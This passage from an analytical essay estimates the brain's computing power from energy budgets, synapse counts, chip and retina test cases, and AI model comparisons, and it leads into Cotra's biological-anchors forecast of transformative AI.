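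The conversion is wrong for most of the brain's synapses. A signal may cross one synapse per millimetre along its route, but each axon it travels through also branches to thousands of others. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives an average human cortical neuron 17,500 synapses and about 100 millimetres of axon within the grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. That is 175 synapses per millimetre. But Lennie treats these thin branches as having no myelin, and by his figures a spike uses about 8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre in them, 160 times Merkle's figure. The two corrections almost cancel, leaving about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of axon energy per synapse. Merkle's total therefore holds up, though partly by luck, and it leaves out the energy used at the synapse itself.

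### How many molecules of ATP the brain uses

Cells get their energy from ATP, which they make from glucose and break down to power pumps and other machinery. Each molecule supplies roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so 20 watts corresponds to 2 × 10²⁰ molecules per second. A synaptic event uses about 10⁵ of them:

2 × 10²⁰ ATP per second ÷ 10⁵ ATP per event = 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second

Measurements of glucose use support the first number. *Reduced Gibbs free energy supply hinders brain information processing during mental fatigue* (2026) gives an average brain mass of 1,509 grams and a glucose consumption of 310 nanomoles per gram per minute. At 38 molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose, this comes to 1.8 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP per second. Other papers use 30 to 32 molecules of ATP per glucose, which would lower the figure to about 1.5 × 10²⁰.

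Here too, two simplifications cancel. The 20 watts is the energy in the glucose, and only about half of it ends up in ATP. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts the usable power of the human brain at 9.6 watts and the energy of one ATP molecule at 0.4 electronvolts, or 6.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Dividing the power by the energy per molecule gives 1.5 × 10²⁰ molecules per second, close to the rough figure. Correcting only one of the two would make the estimate wrong by about a factor of two.

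The energy per event is less certain. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) gives 1.6 × 10⁵ ATP for a synaptic event and 3.8 × 10⁸ for a spike, mostly for pumping sodium and potassium back across the membrane. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of the primate cortex by its number of synapses and gets 1.6 to 2.8 × 10⁵ ATP per synapse per second. At 10⁵ ATP per event, a synapse could handle two or three spikes per second at most, even if the cortex used energy for nothing else.

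The physicist Karlheinz Meier divided the brain's power equally between spikes and synapses. According to Sandberg, Meier assumed 10¹¹ neurons that each fire once per second and use 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike, which takes 10 watts. He also assumed 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive one spike per second and use 10⁻¹⁴ joules per event, which takes another 10 watts. Together these use all of the brain's 20 watts, leaving no energy for keeping the cells alive. The energies are equivalent to 10⁹ ATP molecules per spike and 10⁵ per synaptic event. Meier's figures give 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, half as many as the calculation above, because spikes use half of the energy.

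Published figures for the energy of a spike differ twentyfold, mainly because they include different things. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives about 1.2 × 10⁸ ATP molecules, a figure based on rodent data that covers only the spike itself. Lennie's figure of 2.4 × 10⁹ is for a larger human neuron and includes the energy used at every synapse the spike reaches. About half of that total is used for the currents that the spike causes in the receiving neurons.

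The power and the energy per operation therefore have to cover the same processes. One option is to divide the power used for all signalling by the full energy of an event, including its share of the spike. Another is to divide only the power used at synapses by the energy each event uses there. Dividing the whole brain's power by the energy of a synaptic event alone, as in the calculation that gave 2 × 10¹⁵, produces a higher count than the brain can reach.

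The ATP count is also a check on the protein-based estimates. Thagard's estimate of 10²¹ calculations per second would amount to five for every molecule of ATP the brain uses. This doesn't rule out his estimate, because proteins can change shape through thermal motion without using ATP, but most of the calculations he counts would have to happen that way.

### Where the energy goes

The first detailed energy budget was for rat grey matter. In *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) added up the ions that cross the membrane during each process and calculated the ATP needed to pump them back. For neurons firing four times per second, they attributed 47 percent of the signalling energy to spikes, 34 percent to currents in the receiving neurons and 13 percent to resting potentials, the voltages that cells maintain between spikes.

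Attwell and Laughlin's figure for spikes was too high. Sodium flows in and potassium flows out during a spike, and if the two flows overlap, some of the sodium has no effect on the voltage but the cell still has to pump it out. They assumed that four times the minimum amount of sodium enters, as in the squid giant axon. In later recordings from mammalian cortical neurons, only 24 percent more than the minimum entered. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, redid the calculation with the new figure. The share for spikes fell to 21 percent, and the share for receptors on the receiving neurons rose to 50 percent.

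These percentages leave out housekeeping (work such as replacing worn-out molecules and moving materials around the cell), which the next table includes. The split between spikes and synapses in Lennie's column comes from his breakdown of the energy of a single spike.

| Use of energy | Rat cerebral cortex (Howarth and colleagues) | Rat cerebellar cortex (Howarth and colleagues) | Human cerebral cortex (Lennie) |
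|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeping | 25% | 38% | about 48% |
| Resting potentials | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| Spikes | 16% | 10% | about 6% |
| Synapses | 44% | 18% | about 8% |

Lennie calculated his low figures for spikes and synapses by subtracting other energy uses from the human cortex's total consumption, 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP per minute. Experiments that block the sodium-potassium pump suggest that it uses about half of this total. Of that half, resting potentials need 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves only 3.9 × 10²⁰ for reversing the ion flows that spikes cause, enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. A small percentage error in the larger figures would change this remainder by a larger percentage. If resting potentials used 20 percent less energy than he thought, neurons could fire about two-thirds more often. Howarth and colleagues instead assumed four spikes per second, so the gap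 between 44 and 8 percent reflects different firing rates as well as different species.

Housekeeping is the least certain item. Howarth and colleagues assumed that it takes 25 percent of the cortex's energy, and cite earlier work that puts it at up to 50 percent for the whole brain. Their total for the rat cortex, 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, is below the measured range of 33 to 50, and they think the most likely reason is that they underestimated housekeeping.

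Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, tried to measure housekeeping energy use directly by blocking one process at a time in slices of young rats' brains and recording how much oxygen consumption changed. Rebuilding the cell's internal skeleton accounted for much of the oxygen consumption, with 25 percent going to actin filaments and 22 percent to microtubules. Making fats took 18 percent, while making proteins took little. The three percentages add up to 65, more than the usual figures for housekeeping in a whole brain, so they probably don't carry over directly to a living adult. They do show that a lot of energy can go into a structure for reasons unrelated to computing.

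### How much of the energy goes on computing

Levy and Calvert sorted the brain's energy use by its purpose in processing information, instead of by the part of the cell that uses it. They counted the energy used for spikes and the rest of sending signals as communication, and the energy a neuron uses to process its inputs as computation. They then found that the arrangement giving the most bits of computation per joule required about 2,000 successful synaptic inputs per neuron, close to the number they derived from data.

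Levy and Calvert's energy audit starts from 17.0 watts of glucose for the whole brain. As *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) summarises it, 3.09 watts reaches the cortical grey matter as ATP, and 1.85 watts reaches the white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance axons. The first version of the study, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put cortical computation at 0.2 watts and long-distance communication at more than 20 times as much. The published version, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021), raised the ratio to 35. If computation and communication together use no more than the 4.94 watts for grey and white matter, computation uses at most about 0.14 watts, less than 1 percent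 of the brain's glucose energy.

The table shows how many synaptic events different shares of the brain's energy would allow if each event used 10⁵ ATP molecules or 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The first four rows apply a share to the whole brain's 2 × 10²⁰ ATP per second, even where that share was estimated for the cortex alone.

| Energy assumed to be available for synaptic events | Events per second |
|---|---|
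| All of it | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Half (Meier) | 10¹⁵ |
| 44% (Howarth and colleagues, rat cortex) | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8% (Lennie, human cortex) | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.14 watts (Levy and Calvert's ratio, cortex only) | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

The estimates fall by more than a factor of 100 from the top row to the bottom. Much of this difference depends on which energy use is counted as computing and which as communicating. Howarth and colleagues' budget attributes about 38 percent of the rat cortex's energy use to the receptors where neurons receive their inputs. Applying that share to the human cortex and counting all of it as computation would give about 1.2 watts, more than eight times the limit from Levy and Calvert's ratio. The higher firing rate assumed for rats accounts for some of that gap.

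There may be no natural line between computation and communication. When a neuron fires, it completes a calculation, by comparing its inputs with a threshold, and sends the result. A synapse passes on a signal and multiplies it by a weight. Chips have a similar problem. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times more (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules and a nanojoule 10⁻⁹). The chip can't add numbers it hasn't fetched, so the energy of the whole procedure limits its additions per second, even if an engineer calls the fetching communication.

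Likewise, moving an item in the brain's energy budget from "computation" to "communication" doesn't change the estimated number of synaptic events, as long as the estimator makes the change in both the power and the energy per event. The label matters when estimating how efficiently neurons compute, which was Levy and Calvert's question.

Even a perfect count of synaptic events must be multiplied by the FLOPs needed to model each event to give a figure in FLOP/s. If each event takes 1 to 100 FLOPs, as in Carlsmith's range, 2 × 10¹⁵ events per second correspond to between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is close to the result of counting synapses and spikes, but the two methods are not independent, because the low firing rates in Carlsmith's count are based partly on Lennie's energy calculation.

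### Does energy use track computation?

There are good biological reasons to expect some connection between the brain's energy use and its computation. Every spike lets in ions that the cell has to pump out again, so more signalling takes more energy. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and an animal that wasted much of this would need more food than its competitors.

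Experiments suggest that natural selection did reduce waste. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier work on the synapse that passes signals from the retina to the thalamus, a relay station in the brain. Larger currents there would transmit more information, but the actual currents transmit the most per unit of energy. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2021) found that the visual cortex of underfed mice used less energy and represented what they saw with less precision. Giving the mice leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, restored the precision.

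Energy use also rises with the number of neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 percent. One would expect this if every neuron did a similar amount of computing, but also if every neuron took a similar amount of energy to keep alive.

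Thinking hard takes almost no extra energy, which is harder to square with the premise. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) reports a review by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain performing active tasks uses only 5 percent more energy than a resting one. Perhaps a resting brain computes almost as much as a busy one. *The restless brain* cites estimates that 60 to 80 percent of the brain's energy goes on signalling, though it advises caution about them. Lennie's budget, in which spikes and synapses account for only about 14 percent, suggests instead that most of the energy keeps cells alive and ready to fire. We can't tell which explanation is right from the brain's total power. Changes within a region are more informative. For example, glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50 percent when people go from darkness to viewing a flickering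 pattern.

Some processes use a lot of energy and probably compute very little. A resting potential is a steady voltage, which a model can represent with one constant. In the cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues found that the tiny granule cells use 67 percent of the signalling energy, mostly to maintain resting potentials along axons about 4.5 millimetres long. The Purkinje cells, which produce the output of the cerebellar cortex and have about 26,000 active inputs each, use only 15 percent. Doubling their firing rate would raise the total by 8 percent. An estimate that assigned computation to the cerebellum's cells in proportion to their energy use would therefore largely reflect the length of their axons.

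A process that uses little energy can also take a lot of computation to simulate. The current through NMDA receptors, which made Beniaguev and colleagues' model neuron so hard to imitate, accounts for only part of the energy that neurons use at their receptors. We can use the ATP count to put a limit on how often such currents can flow, but not to estimate how many FLOPs it takes to model one.

The energy a brain uses on a task also doesn't measure how much computation the task needs. Sandberg points out that sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. In an hour, a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules. By the ATP calculation, that is enough for about 7 × 10¹⁸ synaptic events, but a good sorting program needs only about 10,000 comparisons to sort the list.

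### Cannell's claim that the brain is near its practical limits

If evolution had made the brain almost as efficient as any practical machine could be, its energy use would be a much better guide to its computing power. Jacob Cannell defends a claim like this in *Brain Efficiency*. He estimates that the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations per second at low to medium precision, on about 10 watts. He thinks no practical machine could use much less energy for the same work without being worse in some other way, such as being larger or slower.

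Cannell allows for more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. Thermal noise means a fast, reliable operation needs several times that minimum, and moving a bit along a wire uses energy at every step. Reversible computing could avoid some of this energy use in theory, but Cannell thinks it would make a machine too big, too slow or too sensitive to noise. He sees the brain and current computer chips as approaching the same limits from different directions.

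In 2023 a post on the forum LessWrong, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, offered money for serious reviews of Cannell's technical claims. One reader replied that for each synaptic signal, the cell has to take up about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules again and pump back thousands of ions. Each of these steps is irreversible, and the reader couldn't see how such a system could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the thermodynamic limit.

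Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than handle one bit. It stores a weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it, adds the result to the neuron's total and adjusts the weight as the brain learns. Doing this with continuous quantities requires many charge carriers to keep noise down. The critic objected that this still didn't explain why the synapse needs 10,000 molecules.

A simple calculation partly supports Cannell. If molecules act independently, the random variation in a group of N is about √N, so 10,000 molecules give a signal with 1 percent noise, enough to distinguish about 100 levels, or between 6 and 7 bits. With only 100 molecules, the noise would be 10 percent and the signal could carry about 3 bits. Each extra bit of precision therefore takes four times as many molecules. But Lennie assumes that half of all spikes arriving at a synapse release no transmitter, and a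 synapse that unreliable loses most of this precision on any single event. Cannell says that precision is needed mainly to store the weight, which has to build up from many noisy signals. That is a reason to make the weight precise, but a much weaker reason to use so many molecules each time a spike arrives.

At 10⁻¹⁴ joules, a synaptic event uses more than 3 million times the energy needed to erase one bit. Even if it does the work of an 8-bit digital multiplier that erases 512 bits, it uses over 6,000 times the minimum, and Cannell has to attribute the rest to the energy needed for reliability and wiring. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation achieves 10⁸ times fewer bits per joule than the physical optimum. This doesn't directly contradict Cannell, who compares the brain with machines he considers practical rather than with that optimum. The post's organiser accepted that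 distinction and wasn't persuaded by an earlier reply that relied on exotic reversible computers.

Another critic questioned whether the operations are useful. Engineers can often remove many of the units in a trained artificial network without much effect on its behaviour, and the same may be true of neurons. Cannell replied that nobody lowers a graphics processor's FLOP/s rating because a student is running a wasteful program on it. The critic answered that a neuron, unlike a processor, can't multiply whatever numbers a programmer gives it. Also, a process that takes a certain number of FLOPs to simulate doesn't necessarily perform those FLOPs for someone to use.

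This last objection seems the most serious for anyone estimating FLOP/s from energy. Cannell gets 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ by counting synaptic events and treating each as a multiply-and-add, and his case for efficiency depends on that figure. If each event were worth only a hundredth of a multiply-and-add, the brain would be a hundred times less efficient at the same 10 watts. Sandberg warns more generally that someone who first assumes how many operations the brain performs can get any answer about its energy per operation.

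## Testing the methods on chips, the retina and AI models

Nobody can directly check an estimate of the brain's computing power, but researchers can test the same methods on a machine whose computing power is known. A computer chip is the clearest test because its maker publishes that figure. The retina and AI models are more relevant to the brain, but their computing power is less clear.

### Estimating the V100 as if it were a brain

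The V100 graphics processor has 21 billion transistors (Larkin 2018, *NVIDIA Volta Architecture*). Researchers who found one without knowing how it worked could treat the transistors as the functionally relevant parts and allow one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. Carlsmith calculates that this gives 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors × 10⁹ ticks per second, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

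The other methods need the chip's mass and power. Its silicon has an area of 815 square millimetres. If it is about 0.8 millimetres thick, like a standard wafer, it weighs roughly 1.5 grams and contains 3 × 10²² atoms. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the chip's maximum power as 300 watts. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the actual energy of a 16-bit FLOP on a modern chip at about 150 femtojoules. CMOS is the transistor technology that nearly all chips use.

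| What the estimator counts | Result for the V100, per second | Times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's limit for 1.5 grams | 8 × 10⁴⁷ | 8 × 10³³ |
| Simulating every atom | 3 × 10³⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Landauer limit, one bit per FLOP | 10²³ | 10⁹ |
| Landauer limit, 2,048 bits per FLOP (a 16-bit digital multiplier) | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 500,000 |
| Every transistor at every tick | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 200,000 |
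| Only the transistors that switch, about 10% | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 20,000 |
| Power divided by the energy of a real 16-bit FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 20 |

The first four rows give upper limits or the computing power needed for a simulation, not best estimates. The last row comes closest but assumes the most knowledge. The researchers would already have to know that the chip does 16-bit arithmetic and how much energy each operation takes. If they instead divided the power by the energy of switching a single logic gate, which Ho and colleagues put at 0.1 to 100 femtojoules, they would get from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁸.

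Even a chip's true computing power depends on what counts as an operation. In its datasheet, NVIDIA rates one version of the V100 at 7.8 trillion FLOP/s in double precision (64 bits), 15.7 trillion in single precision (32 bits) and 125 trillion for the low-precision arithmetic used in neural networks, which is 16 times the double-precision rating.

### Why the transistor count is too high

Ho and colleagues' figures for a newer chip, the H100, show where most of the error comes from. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 gigahertz and performs 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, so it has 148,000 transistors for every operation it performs per tick. Perhaps a third of its circuitry serves 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves about 50,000 transistors per operation. A simple 4-bit multiplier takes about 300 transistors, and the number grows roughly with the square of the precision, so a 16-bit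 one should take about 4,800. The remaining factor of ten is overhead, such as the logic that controls the calculation.

Most of the error therefore comes from treating each transistor as if it did a whole operation, when multiplying two numbers takes thousands of transistors. Counting one FLOP for every protein or ion channel in the brain may be the same mistake.

Counting arithmetic units instead gives the right answer. The V100 has 5,120 general-purpose cores, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. At 1.53 gigahertz, this comes to 15.7 trillion FLOP/s, which matches the datasheet's figure for single precision. But the researchers had to learn how the chip works to know that these were the units to count.

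A count can also come out too low. The V100 has 640 tensor cores, special units for the arithmetic of neural networks. Counting one FLOP per tensor core per tick gives about 10¹² FLOP/s, but the true figure is 128 times higher because each core does 128 operations per tick. Simple neuron models could underestimate the brain's computing power in the same way if a neuron does a lot of processing between spikes. Analogue circuits are even easier to undercount, because two currents flowing into the same wire add up, so the circuit performs an addition without any transistors.

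### A current chip and the limits of chip-making

The estimate from counting transistors is about as far off for NVIDIA's current Rubin processor. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). NVIDIA's specifications give 160 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision for 40,000 Rubin processors, or 4 × 10¹⁵ each. The table assumes Rubin runs at the same clock speed as the H100.

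| Chip | Transistors × ticks per second | 16-bit FLOP/s | Times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 260,000 |
| H100 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 148,000 |
| Rubin | 6 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 150,000 |

The error is similar enough across the three chips that knowing it for one would be enough to correct the count for the others. But all three are graphics processors from one company. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for 4-bit arithmetic, and compared with that figure the count is only about 12,000 times too high.

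The error from the Landauer limit changes more as chips improve. NVIDIA specifies 100 megawatts for a site with 40,000 Rubin processors, or 2,500 watts per processor including the rest of the site. At the Landauer limit, that is enough to erase about 9 × 10²³ bits per second, which is 200 million times the number of 16-bit operations per second Rubin is rated for. For the V100, the ratio was about 800 million. The gap depends on how much energy a machine uses per operation, which is unknown for the brain.

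Ho and colleagues estimate how far this gap can close for ordinary chips. They start from the least energy that could reliably switch a transistor, between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. They assume that 30 to 3,000 transistors switch for each 4-bit operation, then account for leaking current and the energy needed to charge the wires. Their central estimate of the maximum is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

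On the brain's 20 watts, such a chip could do about 9 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second, close to the top of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The Landauer ceiling for the same power is about 70,000 times higher. An ordinary chip could therefore in principle match the brain on 20 watts if that takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at this precision, but no ordinary chip could if it takes 10¹⁸. The estimate excludes reversible computing and doesn't show how efficiently cells can compute.

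### Simulating an old processor transistor by transistor

The MOS 6502 chip shows how much computing power a simulation can waste by modeling a machine in too much detail. The original ran at about one million ticks per second. When programmers simulated every transistor on a computer running at about a billion ticks per second, the simulated chip managed only a thousand ticks per second, so each of its ticks took a million ticks of the newer computer. The newer computer also does more per tick, and an account that Carlsmith quotes puts it at perhaps two million times faster than the original. By that estimate, the simulation used two billion times as much computing power as the original chip to do the same work.

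The 6502 has only about 3,500 transistors, so the simulation took nearly 300 ticks per transistor at each step. One FLOP per transistor would have been far too little to run this program, though it greatly overstates what the chip computes. Other simulations might be more efficient. A reader pointed out on the AI Impacts page that an embedded processor from the early 2000s can perfectly imitate the Z80, another early chip, because the processor only has to reproduce what the Z80's instructions do.

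In 2017 Kording and another neuroscientist, Eric Jonas, tested whether neuroscience's usual methods could find the right level of detail. They applied the methods to a simulated 6502 processor, in which they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not explain how the processor organises its work. Better recordings of the brain might therefore not be enough to determine what an estimate should count.

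### How far the lesson applies to brains

These tests show that an estimate of computing power based on counting parts can be wrong by a factor of 100,000 or more, even if every number in it is correct. This doesn't mean we should divide brain estimates by 100,000, because synapses aren't equivalent to transistors. A single synapse both stores and applies a weight, which takes many transistors on a chip.

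Engineers also design chips so that small physical details don't matter. A transistor's exact voltage doesn't affect the result as long as it is clearly high or clearly low, so a programmer can ignore nearly all of the physics. Nothing required evolution to separate computation from physics so cleanly, and a neuron's output may depend on details that a chip designer would suppress. If so, simplifying a model of a brain would save less computation than simplifying a model of a V100.

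On the other hand, brains evolved under constraints that engineers don't have. They had to be made of slow, unreliable cells, fit inside a skull and evolve from what earlier animals had. Much of what the brain does might be easy for a machine without those constraints. The chip tests don't show which of these effects is larger.

### How many FLOP/s the retina is worth

The retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects light, is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. It also processes what it detects before about a million ganglion cells send the result to the brain through the optic nerve. Moravec estimated its computing power in 1988 by comparing it with programs for robot vision. He treated the retina as doing two jobs, detecting edges and detecting motion, each of which took his programs about 100 calculations. People stop seeing separate images at about ten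 frames per second, so he got:

10⁶ ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 times per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

This leaves out a lot of what the retina does. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day. Moravec himself noted that people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second.

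Researchers later trained neural networks to predict the activity of real ganglion cells. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a three-layer network to predict how salamander cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recordings, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. In 2017 Eleanor Batty and colleagues used a two-layer network that carries information from one moment to the next. It captured about 80 percent of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells.

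The salamander network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, nearly all of it to process the image, so predicting the responses of more cells adds little computation. If the network covered 2,500 cells at once, it would need about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹³ FLOP/s for a human retina. But the experiments recorded only 5 to 15 cells at a time, which raises the estimate to about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the retina. For Batty's network, Carlsmith estimates about 10⁵ FLOPs for every 0.83 milliseconds. He assigns all of this to a single cell because he is unsure how the computation would scale with more cells, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina.

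Sarpeshkar applied the synapse count to the retina. He counted one multiplication for each of its roughly 10⁹ synapses, 12 times per second, and got at least 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. This is about ten times Moravec's figure and about a thousandth of the lower of the two network figures.

The networks may use much more computation than the retina's task requires. Their designers wanted accurate predictions, not small networks, and the networks predicted individual spikes, while Moravec considered only the retina's task. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 can label ten larger, full-colour images per second with 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network uses, and it presumably has to detect edges to do so.

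But the networks handle only small black-and-white images and a narrow range of scenes, and they don't adapt to changes in light. In 2024 Saad Idrees and colleagues added a model of the light-detecting cells to the front of a similar network, which improved its predictions when brightness changed. The addition may not need much computation, since Meister thinks three variables can capture how the retina adapts to light.

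### Scaling up from the retina to the brain

To turn a retina estimate into a brain estimate, someone has to decide how many retinas the brain is worth. Carlsmith compares several ways:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From Maheswaranathan's 10¹³ | From Batty's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
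| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The results run from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Even with a fixed figure for the retina, the choice of basis can change the answer a thousandfold, so this method still requires us to choose what to count. Some inputs are also surprisingly uncertain. Moravec put the retina's mass at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, a difference that accounts for most of the range in the first row.

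Moravec preferred to compare the retina and the brain by mass and volume, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg replied that the two tissues are too different in structure to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Both methods assume that a gram of tissue or a neuron does about as much computing in the brain as in the retina. The retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain, and its signals mostly travel in one direction, while the cortex is full of loops. Those differences suggest that the brain does more computing per neuron. But Moravec argued that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into most brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival.

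Carlsmith treats the network-based results as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ could be too low. Giving them little weight seems about right, because both the networks and the scaling factors could be off by several orders of magnitude.

### Comparing AI models with parts of the brain

AI models that do human tasks offer another way to apply the functional method. Carlsmith lists three such estimates, two by the engineer Eric Drexler and one by Kurzweil:

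| Task | Cost of running the program, per second | Assumed share of the brain | Result for the whole brain, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (Drexler) | 10⁹ | more than 0.1% | 10¹² |
| Translation (Drexler) | 10¹¹ | 1% | 10¹³ |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil) | 10¹¹ | 0.1% | 10¹⁴ |

Drexler concluded that machines with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. The computing power needed to run an AI model is fairly easy to calculate, but the share of the brain that does a comparable task is a guess.

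Carlsmith tried the same with EfficientNet-B2 and the visual cortex. The early layers of networks like it detect lines and edges, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do. In one study, a model based on such a network explained about half of the explainable variation in those neurons' activity. But what the animal saw could explain more than 15 percent of the total variation in only about half of the 307 neurons recorded. The visual cortex also responds to movement and expectation, and it keeps learning.

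For a low estimate, Carlsmith supposed that labelling images uses 10 percent of the visual cortex's capacity and that fully matching people would take ten times EfficientNet-B2's computation. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain. If labelling instead uses 1 percent of the primary visual cortex and matching people takes a thousand times the model's computation, the estimate rises to between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls these inputs made up and isn't sure that it means anything to say what share of the cortex a task uses, just as it is hard to say what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

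### What it takes to run a language model

A language model does a much wider range of tasks than an image classifier. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Each token takes about two FLOPs, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the model uses. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has 744 billion of them but uses only about 40 billion for each token:

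2 FLOPs × 4 × 10¹⁰ parameters = 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token

At ten tokens per second, somewhat faster than most people read, this comes to 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The true figure is higher, especially for long texts, because this estimate leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. The estimate is about one-twelfth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range and less than a thousandth of his median of 10¹⁵. A V100 can do enough arithmetic for about 1,500 tokens per second, but at one byte per parameter the model would fill the memory of 24 V100s.

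This is enough computation to answer questions, translate and write working code. Harder tasks can take much more, because a model may write and check many attempts before answering. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model of about the same size, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. A perfect Putnam score in six hours is one of Carlsmith's example tasks, and this result is close to it. But the problems had been public for almost a year, and the model used a lot of extra computation to generate and check proofs. With 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a model the size of GLM-5 could write about 270 million tokens in six hours, or more than 20 million for each of the twelve problems.

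A text model doesn't do everything a brain does. It can't guide a surgeon's hand or catch a ball, and its parameters stay fixed while it runs, so it doesn't learn lasting skills as people do when they work. Adding those abilities would take more computation, but we can't estimate how much from the computation used to run a text model.

GLM-5 shows that about 10¹² FLOP/s is enough for many tasks with text, whether the brain's figure is 10¹³ or 10²¹. Its low compute use doesn't show that the brain does little computation, just as the few operations a computer needs to sort a list don't show how much a person's neurons do when sorting it.

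## How the choice changes an AI forecast

In 2020, before language models could do a wide range of tasks, AI forecasters had little to compare a future machine with except the brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used an estimate of the brain's computing power to work out when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes the method as estimating how much it would cost to train a brain-sized model to do the hardest human tasks, then asking when somebody will be willing to pay that much.

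### From running a brain to training one

Cotra assumed that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving about one spike per second. At one FLOP per spike, that makes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which she raised tenfold to 10¹⁶ for several of her calculations. Both figures are estimates of the computing power needed to run a brain-sized model. She estimated the computation needed to train one using several methods, which she called anchors.

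Her lifetime anchor starts from the assumption that a model learns from as much experience as a person does:

training FLOPs = brain FLOP/s × seconds of learning

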